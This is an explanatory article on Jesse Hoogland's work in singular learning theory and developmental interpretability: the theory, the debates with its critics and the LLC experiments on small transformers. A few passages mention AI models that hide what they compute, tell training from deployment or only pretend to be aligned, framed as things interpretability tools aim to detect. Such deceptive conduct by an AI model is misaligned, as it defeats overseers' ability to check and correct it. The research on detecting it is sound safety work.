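# Jesse Hoogland on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability

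## Hoogland's first case for singular learning theory, 2022 to 2023

Jesse Hoogland is an AI safety researcher who studies how neural networks develop during training. He has a background in physics, according to *Jesse Hoogland*, his profile from MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to alignment research. MATS lists him as a winter 2022–23 scholar in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI. He later co-founded and directed Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. In June 2026 he joined the founding team of Resolution, a larger organisation that combines researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team.

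Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed in the 2000s. It covers models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Hoogland has explained it to alignment researchers, argued that it matters for safety, and later worked with others to test it. In the AXRP podcast episode *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), he said its core idea is that "the geometry of the loss landscape is key to understanding neural networks".

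### Training, and the puzzle of generalisation

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that chain. Developers train it by choosing a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the examples in a dataset. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. If a network had only two weights, its loss landscape would be a hilly surface above a flat map, and we could picture training as a walk downhill. For a real network, the map has millions or billions of dimensions.

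A useful network has to generalise, which means doing well on examples it wasn't trained on as well as those it was. Classical statistics gives some reason to expect large networks to fail at this, because they often have more weights than training examples. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through every point and still swing wildly in between. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks to fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, which showed that the networks could memorise noise. It was therefore puzzling that they generalised well when trained on real labels.

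SLT approaches this through Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings w of the weights rather than picking one. It starts with a prior and multiplies the prior at each w by the probability that w assigns to the n training examples, which is exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average training loss. Rescaling the product gives the posterior. The total Z of the unscaled product over a region of weights is proportional to the region's posterior probability, and the region's free energy is F = −log Z. The region with the lowest free energy therefore has the highest posterior probability. Physicists use the same quantity to study gases and magnets, and Hoogland relied heavily on this parallel.

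### Why counting weights fails

The textbook estimate of F assumes that the loss near its minimum has the shape of a bowl, rising quadratically in every direction. The posterior then becomes a Gaussian whose width in each direction shrinks like 1/√n as data accumulates. In d dimensions its volume shrinks like n^(−d/2), and the negative logarithm of that gives

F ≈ nL + (d/2) log n,

where L is the lowest loss in the region. Statisticians know this as the Bayesian information criterion. The first term rewards a good fit and the second charges for complexity, at half of log n per parameter.

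If the weights can move in some direction without changing the function that the network computes, the loss is flat along that direction. Extra data never narrows the posterior there, so the penalty of half of log n should not apply. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss, then has a zero eigenvalue, and the Gaussian formula divides by zero. A common remedy is to add a tiny constant to the matrix. In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland (2023) called this "a dirty, insidious practice", because the zero directions reduce the effective number of parameters.

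Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give the formal distinction, following Watanabe. A model is regular if different weights always give different probability distributions and if its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere, which means roughly that every small change of the weights has a first-order effect on the predictions. Every other model is singular. For singular models Watanabe proved that the penalty takes another form:

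F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The number λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. It equals d/2 in a regular model, which gives the old formula, but can be far smaller in a singular model.

The definition of λ uses the volume V(ε) of the set of weights whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1), where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. With n examples, most of the posterior is concentrated on weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, the volume of that set is proportional to n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm gives the λ log n term in the free energy.

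If a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w², the set of weights with loss below ε runs from −√ε to √ε and has width 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4). Cutting ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ shrinks the first width from 0.02 to 0.0002, but the second only from 0.2 to 0.02. λ is the exponent of ε, so it is 1/2 for the first loss and 1/4 for the second, although each has one parameter and a single lowest point. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as approximately the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small ε is halved.

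If researchers measure V(ε) only in a small ball around one trained setting of the weights, the exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC). This is the version they can apply to an actual network, and they estimate it by sampling nearby weights. The definition uses the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution, not the training loss.

A short calculation links λ to generalisation. A Bayesian learner's expected loss on the next example equals the average rise in free energy when that example joins the dataset. Going from n to n + 1 examples raises log n by about 1/n, so the expected loss is about L + λ/n. With 10,000 examples, a regular model with 1,000 parameters has λ = 500 and an excess loss of 0.05. A singular model of the same size with λ = 50 has an excess loss of only 0.005, so a model with many weights can still generalise well if λ is small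 enough.

### The "one weird trick"

In a post he wrote during the MATS programme, Hoogland uses this theory to propose that neural networks generalise because their λ can change during training. The mechanism he proposes is symmetry, by which he means a change to the weights that doesn't alter the computation.

Some symmetries come with the architecture. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections to the next layer, does not change the network's output. With the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, neither does doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out. Hoogland calls these symmetries generic and finds them not very interesting, since they are present at every setting of the weights and so cannot favour one setting over another. Non-generic symmetries exist only at particular settings,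 and training can create or destroy them. In the simplest case, a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, so its incoming weights can take any value. In another, several nonzero weights cancel one another out.

For a neuron that computes a·tanh(bx), λ depends on which output gives the lowest loss. If the best output is zero, the loss is lowest whenever a = 0 or b = 0. These settings form a cross, the loss near its centre behaves like a²b², and λ is 1/2. If the best output is tanh(x), the loss is lowest only at a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. The loss is an ordinary bowl around each of these points, and λ is 1, twice as large as in the first case even though the neuron has the same two weights.

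The centre of that cross is a singularity, a point where the set of minima has no well-defined tangent. Hoogland's central claim was that singularities, more than flatness in general, determine how well a model generalises. The cross illustrates this only weakly, since λ is already 1/2 along its arms and the centre gains only a logarithmic factor. A better example is the loss (w₁² − w₂³)², whose minima form a curve with a cusp at the origin. There λ is 5/12, compared with 1/2 elsewhere on the curve. As the number of examples n grows, the posterior slowly concentrates around the cusp, whose advantage grows like n^(1/12), a factor of about three at a million examples. To find λ at more complicated points, Watanabe used the resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry, to change coordinates until the loss becomes a product of powers, from which one can calculate λ.

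This leads Hoogland to what he calls internal model selection. Statisticians use the classical criterion to compare separate models with different numbers of parameters. In a singular model, the comparison is between regions of one weight space. Suppose one region has a loss lower by 0.01 but a λ higher by 5. At n = 1,000, the lower loss reduces the free energy by 10 and the higher λ raises it by about 35, so the posterior concentrates in the simpler region. At n = 10,000, the reduction is 100 and the increase is about 46, so the posterior moves to the more accurate region. In SLT, such a move is called a phase transition. Hoogland suggested that ordinary training makes similar trade-offs, which would explain why networks learn simple functions first and complicated ones later. When a reader asked about it, he said that this part of Watanabe's book was more conjectural than most of the rest.

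### The objections he dismissed and those he accepted

The post ends with a list of objections, most of which Hoogland dismissed, some with better reasons than others. To the complaint that SLT deals in probability distributions while practitioners fit functions, he replied that one can usually recover a probabilistic interpretation. This is fair, since minimising squared error, for example, amounts to assuming Gaussian noise. To the objection that nobody trains a network to its minimum loss, he replied that he expected most results to hold for any set of weights with the same loss. λ is hard to compute for realistic networks, but he hoped that theorists would solve one-layer cases and work upwards. He did not think it would matter much that the networks in use have different activation functions from the ones theorists had analysed. He answered only "Idk man, seems unimportant" to the objection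 that Watanabe's theorems assume analytic functions, which ReLU networks are not.

He was also relaxed about the formula for F holding as n goes to infinity, remarking that a few trillion tokens are much closer to infinity than to zero. This overlooks the fact that the theorem keeps the model fixed while the data grow. Developers enlarge both together, so n may be huge and still not large relative to the network.

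The last objection on this list was that SLT is only a fancy way of restating the standard view, that SGD finds broad, flat basins and that models in such basins generalise. Hoogland apologised for some "introduction-clickbaiting" and said that he did expect small eigenvalues of the Hessian to be a useful guide to how well a specific model generalises. He thought SLT answers a different question, which is why models should generalise on average.

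He accepted three objections as real. The theory's "generalization error" is a more contrived quantity than the test error engineers care about. The standard presentation also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, which never happens with real data. He thought that extending the results was manageable for one class of models but unexplored for the others. Finally, he did not know what Bayesian inference has to do with SGD, which he called his "overall biggest source of doubt".

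The doubt is justified, because a posterior is a distribution over all weights at once, and a region can dominate it just by being large. SGD follows one path from one starting point for a limited time, and it may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. Hoogland thought it conceivable that an argument would cover any process that lowers free energy, but he didn't have one. He was more careful in the comments than in the title, writing that the claim was exact for Bayesian inference and "still conjectural for real NNs", with some early support from experiments on small models.

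One reader pointed out to Hoogland that weight decay, which penalises large weights, removes many flat directions and yet improves generalisation. Hoogland agreed that it often breaks these symmetries but expected the singularities of the underlying landscape to keep a large influence. Another reader imagined fitting three points with polynomials. Every polynomial of degree two or more can fit them exactly, and each extra coefficient adds another flat direction to the set of perfect fits, so the argument seemed to imply that a polynomial of degree 19 is no more complex than a quadratic. Hoogland replied that we only have access to the training loss, which did not resolve the problem. The definition of λ in Lau and colleagues resolves it by using the population loss, so that flatness caused only by scarce data does not lower λ. Over a continuous range of inputs, different coefficients give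 different curves, so polynomial regression is a regular model and λ is half the number of coefficients, which is 1.5 for the quadratic and 10 for degree 19.

### The companion posts

Hoogland tried to give an intuition for SGD in *Spooky action at a distance in the loss landscape* (2023). He suggested that late in training, the differences between batches move the weights randomly along the bottom of the landscape, and singularities trap this motion. On a graph of two loops that share one point, a random walker visits the shared point twice as often as any other. In his simulation of Brownian motion in two crossing valleys, the crossing collected more probability than predicted by the Gibbs measure, the standard physics formula. This evidence is weak. Exact Brownian motion in a fixed landscape settles into the Gibbs measure, so the excess probably came from the simulation's finite steps.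 Hoogland labelled the argument "hand-waving/qualitative/physics-y jabber", and when a commenter objected that random motion finds good solutions only if points near singularities already generalise better, he agreed that he had overstated the conclusion.

In the post *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, dated 22 February, Hoogland (2023) criticised classical learning theory for proving loose worst-case bounds about systems that nobody uses. He argued that SLT was the most likely route to a real theory because it connects the structure of individual models to the behaviour of the whole class. He also warned that a good theory could speed up AI capabilities, and that a wrong one could lead alignment researchers to neglect important parts of the problem. Commenters asked for predictions about real networks, and he conceded that he had not yet presented enough evidence. The debate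 over the older tools has continued. The position paper *Deep Learning Is Not so Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that long-standing frameworks of the kind he criticised are sufficient to explain generalisation, while Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a scientific theory is now emerging.

In a sequel, Hoogland called empirical risk minimization fundamentally confused. This framework defines learning as finding the function with the lowest average loss on the data. Hoogland objected that it hides the probabilities behind the loss and throws away too much. Two classifiers that each score 50% look identical by average loss even if they disagree on every input. Vinayak Pathak, who had published on the method, replied that it is an elegant solution to a precisely stated mathematical problem, and that it is fair to question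 the problem but not the solution. Hoogland later agreed with Pathak and called the post outdated and overly provocative.

Hoogland stood by the last essay of the group, "Generalization, from thermodynamics to statistical physics", which he published as sole author on 30 November 2023. The essay sorts theories of generalisation by what they are meant to bound. Classical theory bounds the error of every model in a class at once, and fails because some networks in the class memorise noise. Much later work bounds the error of one trained model by its robustness to perturbation, but these bounds are still too loose. SLT considers regions of similar models, which lie between a single model and a whole class. For an ideal Bayesian learner with plenty of data, it predicts the error itself rather than just an upper bound. Hoogland thought that this more or less settled why networks are able to generalise,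 but not how they do it. A commenter added that nobody had explained why natural data should lead to highly singular solutions, or how far the Bayesian results apply to networks trained with SGD.

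## The 2023 research agenda and its critics

### From a summit to an organisation

Hoogland's posts left open how much of SLT applies to networks trained with SGD, and hardly any alignment researchers yet knew enough of the mathematics to find out. The Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit, held in Berkeley for two weeks from 19 June 2023, brought them together with mathematicians to work on this. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) describes a week of live-streamed tutorials followed by a week of research talks. The announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity* (2023), lists Hoogland among the speakers. According to the MATS page *Developmental Interpretability*, he and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gave the closing talk of the tutorials, in which they sketched what SLT could contribute to alignment.

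On 12 July Hoogland, Murfet, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden published a research agenda that had grown out of the meeting. They were also the core team in the funding proposal that Hoogland posted on Manifund, a site where donors support individual projects. Timaeus, which they had begun to plan in June, was announced in October with a grant of $142,000. One of the main donors was Evan Hubinger, whose MATS stream Hoogland had joined the previous winter. Hoogland co-founded the organisation and was its contact for donors, but Murfet had established the research agenda.

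In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) started from mechanistic interpretability, which usually tries to work out what algorithm a finished network's weights carry out. They proposed following the network through training instead and explaining each structure as it forms, much as a biologist explains an animal's organs by studying the embryo. One of their two main examples was the induction head, a component of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had found in 2022 that these heads form within a short stretch of training, during which the model gets much better at using earlier context.

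Hoogland and his co-authors called such changes phase transitions. They expected these transitions to be easy to find because measurable quantities change sharply during them. They also hoped the same transitions would recur in different networks, since physical systems with different microscopic details behave alike near certain phase transitions. They thought networks learn enough through phase transitions to make them a useful unit of study, though not that networks learn everything this way.

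### Two meanings of "phase transition"

A phase transition in SLT's sense happens in the posterior as the amount of data grows. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 10, while solution B has a lower loss, 0.04, but is more complex, with λ = 50. The formula nL + λ log n gives a free energy of about 592 for A and 861 for B at 10,000 samples, so almost all the posterior probability is on A. At 100,000 samples the values are about 5,115 for A and 4,576 for B, so almost all the probability is on B. The two free energies are equal at about 42,600 samples, where 0.01n = 40 log n.

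The switch from A to B is sudden, although the formula is continuous. Near the crossing, the difference in free energy changes by 1 for about every 110 extra samples, and each change of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of B by e. The odds therefore go from 100 to 1 in favour of A to 100 to 1 in favour of B within roughly 1,000 samples.

An abrupt change during one SGD run is a different kind of event, because it occurs as the number of training steps increases, not the number of samples in a posterior. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that one training run resembles an individual particle, for which physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition. They still conjectured that most of what deep learning researchers call phase transitions during training are phase transitions in the sense of SLT. They reasoned that the geometry of the loss landscape governs both the path of SGD and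 the free energy of each region. That makes a relation likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the two kinds of transition coincide. They supported the conjecture with one toy model of how networks store more features than they have neurons, in which they had checked the details by hand.

A commenter on the Timaeus announcement thought that researchers were using the term "phase transition" too loosely. Many networks have S-shaped loss curves, but a simpler mechanism can produce them. If an output depends on the product of two weights that both start near zero, the gradient on each is proportional to the other, so learning is slow until both have grown and then speeds up. The commenter asked whether anyone had established a phase transition in the physicist's sense outside toy networks, and wanted researchers to say which sense they meant.

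One of the researchers who had studied the toy model proposed a test in reply. If SGD moves from A to B and B has the lower loss, then with enough data the posterior will also prefer B. It will have preferred A at smaller sample sizes only if λ is lower at A. Researchers can therefore estimate λ before and after an abrupt change to gather evidence that it reflects a Bayesian transition. The researcher conceded that nobody had yet established such transitions in larger networks, but was reasonably confident that they exist. The reply clarified the terminology, but the test could not confirm the conjecture, because even when λ is higher at B, SGD may have moved there for reasons unrelated to the trade-off between loss and complexity.

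### From a detected change to a safer model

The safety case starts from the observation that testing a system's inputs and outputs can't show what it is computing. A model might have learned to work out an answer and then hide it, or to tell whether it is being trained or in use. Many alignment proposals assume that interpretability tools will catch this, but inspecting every part of a large model at every point in training would be very expensive.

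Hoogland and colleagues proposed to narrow the search. Researchers would first detect changes in a network's internal structure using λ and the singular fluctuation, a second quantity from SLT that measures how much the model's fit to the data varies across the posterior. They would then trace each change to a subset of the weights and relate it to the structures already present. Evaluators and mechanistic interpretability researchers would know when and where to look, which would reduce the work of checking the model. Ideally, developers could step in before a dangerous capability or a misaligned value formed, or stop the training run.

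A rise in λ shows that a region of weights has become more complex, but either an improvement in the model's grammar or a new capacity for deception could cause it. The plan therefore depended on other methods to identify what had formed. The agenda acknowledged that its authors did not yet know how to devise finer measurements or what kind of mathematical object the new structure was.

They also had a more ambitious hope, which they explained by analogy with the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic. In one simple model of computation, a program is the same thing as a record of its construction from basic parts by fixed rules. They suggested that the history of a network's phase transitions might serve as such a record, with each transition as one step. The trained network would then consist of this history and perceptual knowledge that varies more from one network to another. They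 cited only preliminary work on a different class of learning machines, so the idea was still little more than an analogy.

### How the plan could fail

Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways the agenda could fail. Transitions might be too rare, with a few large structures such as induction heads forming abruptly while almost everything else grows gradually. They might be too frequent, happening almost constantly somewhere in the weights, with no good way to pick out the ones that matter. They might be too large, each involving most of the model, so that researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network each time. Or they might be too isolated, so that researchers could understand each structure but not combine them into an account of the final model.

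They offered much evidence only on size. They cited experiments in which networks learned well even when restricted to very few directions in weight space, and others in which researchers pruned many weights from a network without harming it. The pruning results are more relevant here. Moving along a single direction in weight space can change every weight slightly, so learning along a few directions doesn't mean that only a few weights are involved.

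The agenda allowed six months for a first round of checks. The team would finish analysing the toy model, repeat the analysis for induction heads, and then study a range of networks already known to contain interpretable structure. In each case they would look for transitions, examine the network at those points, and compare their findings with the structures present at the end of training. They also planned to sort the weights involved in each transition into state variables, control variables and irrelevant ones. These terms come from catastrophe theory, where a gradual change in the control variables can make the state variables jump.

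The team expected to know by the end whether the approach "has legs", but did not say how much of a network's structure would have to form in transitions to show that it did. In his closing report on Manifund, Hoogland listed completed papers for the toy model and the induction heads, and left the sorting of weights for later work. Timaeus wrote in a later funding appeal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, that the research had "validated" the approach, but this was largely the team's own judgement because it had set no threshold in advance.

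### Skalse's case against SLT as an explanation of generalisation

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argued against the older claim that SLT explains why neural networks generalise. Skalse, an alignment researcher who had attended the summit, accepted Watanabe's theorems but thought people in AI safety were exaggerating their importance.

Skalse argued that SLT cannot explain generalisation because it abstracts away from the sources of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to choose some of the functions that fit its data over others. In a Bayesian learner, this bias comes from the prior over the weights and from the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights. SLT's theorems guarantee good predictions only relative to the prior implicit in the machine, so we would still need a reason to think that this prior suits the problems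 we face.

To show what could go wrong, he described a learning machine with 15 weights that fits polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The machine is given one data point, x = 1 and y = 1. The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit it, and most people would call the constant function simpler. The constant function requires the last product to equal 1, which restricts all five of its weights. The function x⁴ only requires that product to be zero, so if one weight is zero, the other four can take any value. Skalse concluded that x⁴ has the lowest λ, so the machine is biased towards complicated functions even though it satisfies every assumption of SLT.

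Two commenters rightly questioned whether x⁴ has the lowest λ. If the inputs vary enough for the population loss to distinguish the polynomials, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ, whether it is zero or not, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial the machine can express. The extra freedom around x⁴ raises only the multiplicity, from 7 to 11, which adds a logarithmic factor to the volume.

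The example is easy to repair, though. In a machine with two weights, f(x) = ax⁴ + b⁵, the function x⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/10 = 0.6, while the simpler constant function 1 has λ = 1. The repaired example supports Skalse's general point that a low λ need not go with a simple function, and that whether it does depends on the parameter-function map.

Hoogland replied (in *All of Jesse Hoogland's Comments + Replies*) that the example is probably pathological because all its symmetries are generic, whereas neural networks also have the non-generic symmetries his earlier post had emphasised. For instance, the graph of a ReLU network with one input is a line made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears from the function, and the hidden kink can move along the straight stretch without changing the network's output. Functions with fewer visible kinks allow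 more of this movement, so in this case simplicity does go with a lower λ.

Skalse thought this was probably true of neural networks but repeated that one can choose a parameterisation in which it is false. Hoogland agreed, and accepted that one needs to understand the parameter-function map. But in physics, a system's symmetries determine its large-scale behaviour near a critical point, and most other details are irrelevant. Hoogland conjectured that something similar might hold for neural networks, in which case most details of the map wouldn't matter and the geometry of the loss landscape might contain all that we need. Skalse answered that fully connected and convolutional networks generalise differently, and that the map is responsible for the difference. Only experiments on real architectures could show whether Hoogland's conjecture was right.

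Murfet's reply did more to settle the dispute. He separated two questions: how models with more weights than they need can generalise at all, and why neural networks in particular do so on real data. He thought SLT had come close to answering the first, leaving aside some doubts about SGD and finite data. He thought it had only reduced the second to asking why neural networks have a low λ on natural datasets. Skalse said this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also accepted that some writing about SLT had misled people, including some he had met at the summit. He called the title of Hoogland's "one weird trick" post clickbait but defended its text as more careful. He said the value of SLT, for the time being, lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure.

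In another reply, Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map, so SLT doesn't ignore the map. Skalse's premise is therefore false as he worded it. But Watanabe's theorems do hold for a very wide range of maps, so they cannot single out neural networks on their own.

Another commenter did use facts about networks. If a three-neuron network generated the data and we fit a four-neuron network to it, the spare neuron creates flat directions and lowers λ, so the larger network learns simple data more easily than complex data. Skalse replied that this argument assumes the world resembles a small neural network. It does assume that, but any explanation of why networks succeed on real data has to assume something about the data.

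Skalse's rival explanation also doesn't explain why neural networks generalise better than other models. Skalse argued that randomly chosen weights are exponentially more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones, and that SGD behaves roughly like random sampling among the weights that fit the data. A commenter replied that any simple parameter-function map, including the one for ordinary polynomials, gives very complex functions little prior probability, yet polynomials often generalise badly.

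The two sides also disagreed about finite data. Skalse considered generalisation with unlimited data uninteresting because classical theory already explains it. Murfet thought that only experiments could show whether the large-data formulas are useful at realistic sample sizes, and said they had worked surprisingly well in the toy model. Dmitry Vaintrob, who had run his own experiments on small networks, wrote in the same discussion that realistic datasets were large enough to measure SLT's quantities. He later became more critical, arguing in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that errors in the approximation can be very large in high-dimensional networks, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters.

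### Are phase transitions the right target?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning for alignment, reviewed the agenda in late 2024. She called it one of the most interesting in the field but doubted that phase transitions should be at its centre. She wanted a theory of generalisation to come first, because an alignment method has to generalise correctly from the data available. By then Murfet had shifted the emphasis towards phase transitions, where he thought SLT had most to offer.

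Kosoy also said SLT was missing two things. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so SLT needs a version for a practical algorithm such as SGD. She suggested looking for a geometric quantity that governs how long a sampling algorithm takes to settle, just as λ governs how much data a learner needs. SLT also needs to explain what distinguishes architectures such as transformers from other singular models, which is close to Skalse's complaint. She thought SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning if researchers found both.

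The defenders only partly answered the objection about SGD. In a later comment, Hoogland wrote that there were good empirical reasons to expect the Bayesian results to carry over to SGD, since the LLC rises from about zero during training in a wide range of models. One would expect the LLC to rise if networks trade simplicity for accuracy, but the rise doesn't show that SGD and the posterior make that trade at the same point. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, a mathematician in the same research community, said he did not think anyone had claimed a naive equivalence between SGD and Bayesian learning outside toy models. The 2023 conjecture was weaker than such an equivalence, but it covered real networks, and no argument in these discussions established it.

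John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought Hoogland and colleagues had understated their case. He argued that a model changes slowly between transitions, so people watching it have time to see where it is heading, but that extrapolation fails at a transition. That makes transitions the most important moments to detect, no matter how much of the network forms at other times. In another discussion, Hoogland similarly argued that not every dangerous capability has to appear in a phase transition, but that those that do are more dangerous because we can't anticipate them. This argument is better than the original because it holds even if transitions are rare. It does assume that people can see gradual changes coming, and they would get no warning of a slow change in something nobody measures.

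Mikhail Samin asked whether the method could give any warning before a transition. His example was grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later, quite suddenly, begins to generalise. Samin suspected that the network builds the general algorithm gradually, long before its output changes. If so, a method that detects the algorithm only once it affects performance will miss most of the process. Murfet answered that training and test performance lag behind the transition, and that λ had seemed to move earlier in the toy model. He did not know whether it would move early enough in Samin's scenario. He guessed that the information needed to understand a new structure is present at the transition itself, so researchers wouldn't have to trace it back step by step.

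Samin also asked whether predicting transitions would help people build more capable AI, a question Murfet did not address in his reply. Timaeus acknowledged in its announcement that progress in SLT could speed up capabilities, and promised to have arrangements for managing that risk by the end of its first research sprint. Hoogland's proposal on Manifund had already included a confidential assessment of the risk.

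## Measuring how networks develop, 2023 to 2026

### Estimating λ by sampling

The agenda depended on measuring λ in networks too complicated for anyone to calculate it exactly. In 2023, Lau and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it, and Hoogland and van Wingerden explained the method to alignment researchers later that year in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*.

Rearranging the free energy formula gives λ ≈ (F − nL)/log n. The difficulty is F, which nobody can compute directly for a large network. Watanabe had proved in 2013 that an average can take its place. We first weaken the influence of the data by multiplying the loss term in the posterior by β = 1/log n. Over this flatter posterior, the average of nLₙ matches F in its leading terms. Substituting it into the formula gives the estimate

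λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at w*),

where w* is the trained network's own setting of the weights.

A program collects the samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starting at w*. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. The program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, discards the early steps and averages the loss over the rest. Each step takes about as much computation as one of ordinary training. With n = 10,000, nβ is about 1,086, so an average rise in loss of 0.05 gives λ̂ ≈ 54.

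We can check the formula on the losses w² and w⁴, for which λ is 1/2 and 1/4. For w², the flatter posterior is a bell curve proportional to exp(−nβw²), and the average of nβw² over it is 1/2. For w⁴, the average of nβw⁴ is 1/4. A direction in which the loss never changes adds nothing to the average.

The user must choose several settings, although the true λ depends on none of them. The localisation strength γ sets how hard the sampler pulls the weights back towards w*. If γ is too small, the sampler can wander into a region with lower loss, and the estimate may be negative. If γ is too large, the samples depend mostly on the pull and little on the loss. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the loss constrains the samples, and the step size sets the length of each move and the amount of noise. Timaeus published devinterp, a Python library that runs the sampler and returns the estimate.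 Hoogland and van Wingerden warned its users to expect tedious tuning and some negative or infinite values, calling the method "a research tool, not a plug-and-play observable printing press". They cared less about exact values than about whether more complex models got higher estimates.

### Why not count parameters or measure curvature?

Hoogland and van Wingerden wanted to distinguish models that pass the same tests but might behave differently later, such as an aligned model and one that only pretends to be aligned. Comparing weights doesn't work in a singular model, and neither does comparing losses, because different functions can have the same loss. They proposed comparing λ instead. If two models have different values of λ, they differ in some substantial way, though equal values don't show that the models are alike. A difference in λ also wouldn't show which model was deceptive.

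The number of parameters, d, only gives an upper bound of d/2 on λ. Curvature doesn't determine λ either. The losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a zero Hessian at the origin, but λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

The case against the Hessian was somewhat overstated. *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* proves that if the Hessian of a network with d weights has rank r, the learning coefficient λ lies between r/2 and r/2 + (d − r)/4. For a network with a million weights and a Hessian of rank 100,000, λ must be between 50,000 and 275,000. That range is wide, but much more informative than the parameter count alone.

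Lau and colleagues showed that the estimate can detect differences that don't show up in the training loss. They trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy, even though most runs reached near-zero training loss.

### Stages in two small transformers

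Hoogland's main experimental test of the agenda was *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, a study first titled "The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning" and published in 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed two small transformers through training. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of the input to later ones.

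One transformer was a language model with about three million weights and two layers of attention heads, which learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression. It received a series of pairs (x, y) that followed a linear rule with some noise, and had to predict y for a new x. The rule changed from one series to the next, so the model had to infer it from the pairs in that series.

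The team estimated the LLC at many points in training, smoothed the curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Language model predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common phrases of three or four tokens and begins to use word position |
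| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and the model starts to learn from context |
| LM5 | 17,000 onwards | No significant change found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Regression model predicts zero, the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| LR3–LR4 | 40,000–320,000 | Improves on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones |
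| LR5 | 320,000 onwards | No significant change found |

The team drew the boundaries from a single number, without using any knowledge of induction heads, yet the boundaries separated recognisable steps in the formation of a known circuit. Other training runs gave similar divisions. In the regression model, the Hessian statistics the team tried did not show the boundaries clearly. But the team looked for changes after drawing the boundaries, and a network in training is always changing in some way, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often arbitrary boundaries would have matched changes equally well.

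The LLC also fell during some stages, which the simple account of training does not predict. In LM3, the estimated LLC fell while the loss barely changed. It also fell in LR3 and LR4, when many weights in the regression model's normalisation layers went to zero. The output then no longer depended on many other weights, which probably explains part of the fall. A lower λ at the same loss reduces the free energy, so the falls don't contradict Watanabe's formula, but Hoogland and colleagues described a full theoretical explanation as an open problem.

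The researchers found one early sign of the induction circuit in LM2. The heads that would later form it began to read from and write to the same directions before the outputs or attention patterns had measurably changed. This bears on Samin's question about early warning, but the sign came from a separate measure of how heads connect, and the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit.

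Hoogland led the regression experiments and Wang led the language modelling. Murfet had the idea of dividing training by the LLC.

The results also led Timaeus to borrow the term "developmental stages" from biology. In its 2024 progress report, "Timaeus's First Four Months", Timaeus explained that the changes were consistent with phase transitions in the Bayesian sense but were not necessarily fast in training steps. LR4, for instance, lasted almost 200,000 steps. The new term fits the data better but implies less. The original safety argument relied on sudden changes that nobody could extrapolate, and a slow stage may be predictable. Timaeus still expected enough of the important structure to form in stages to make the approach worthwhile.

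### Complexity inside the network

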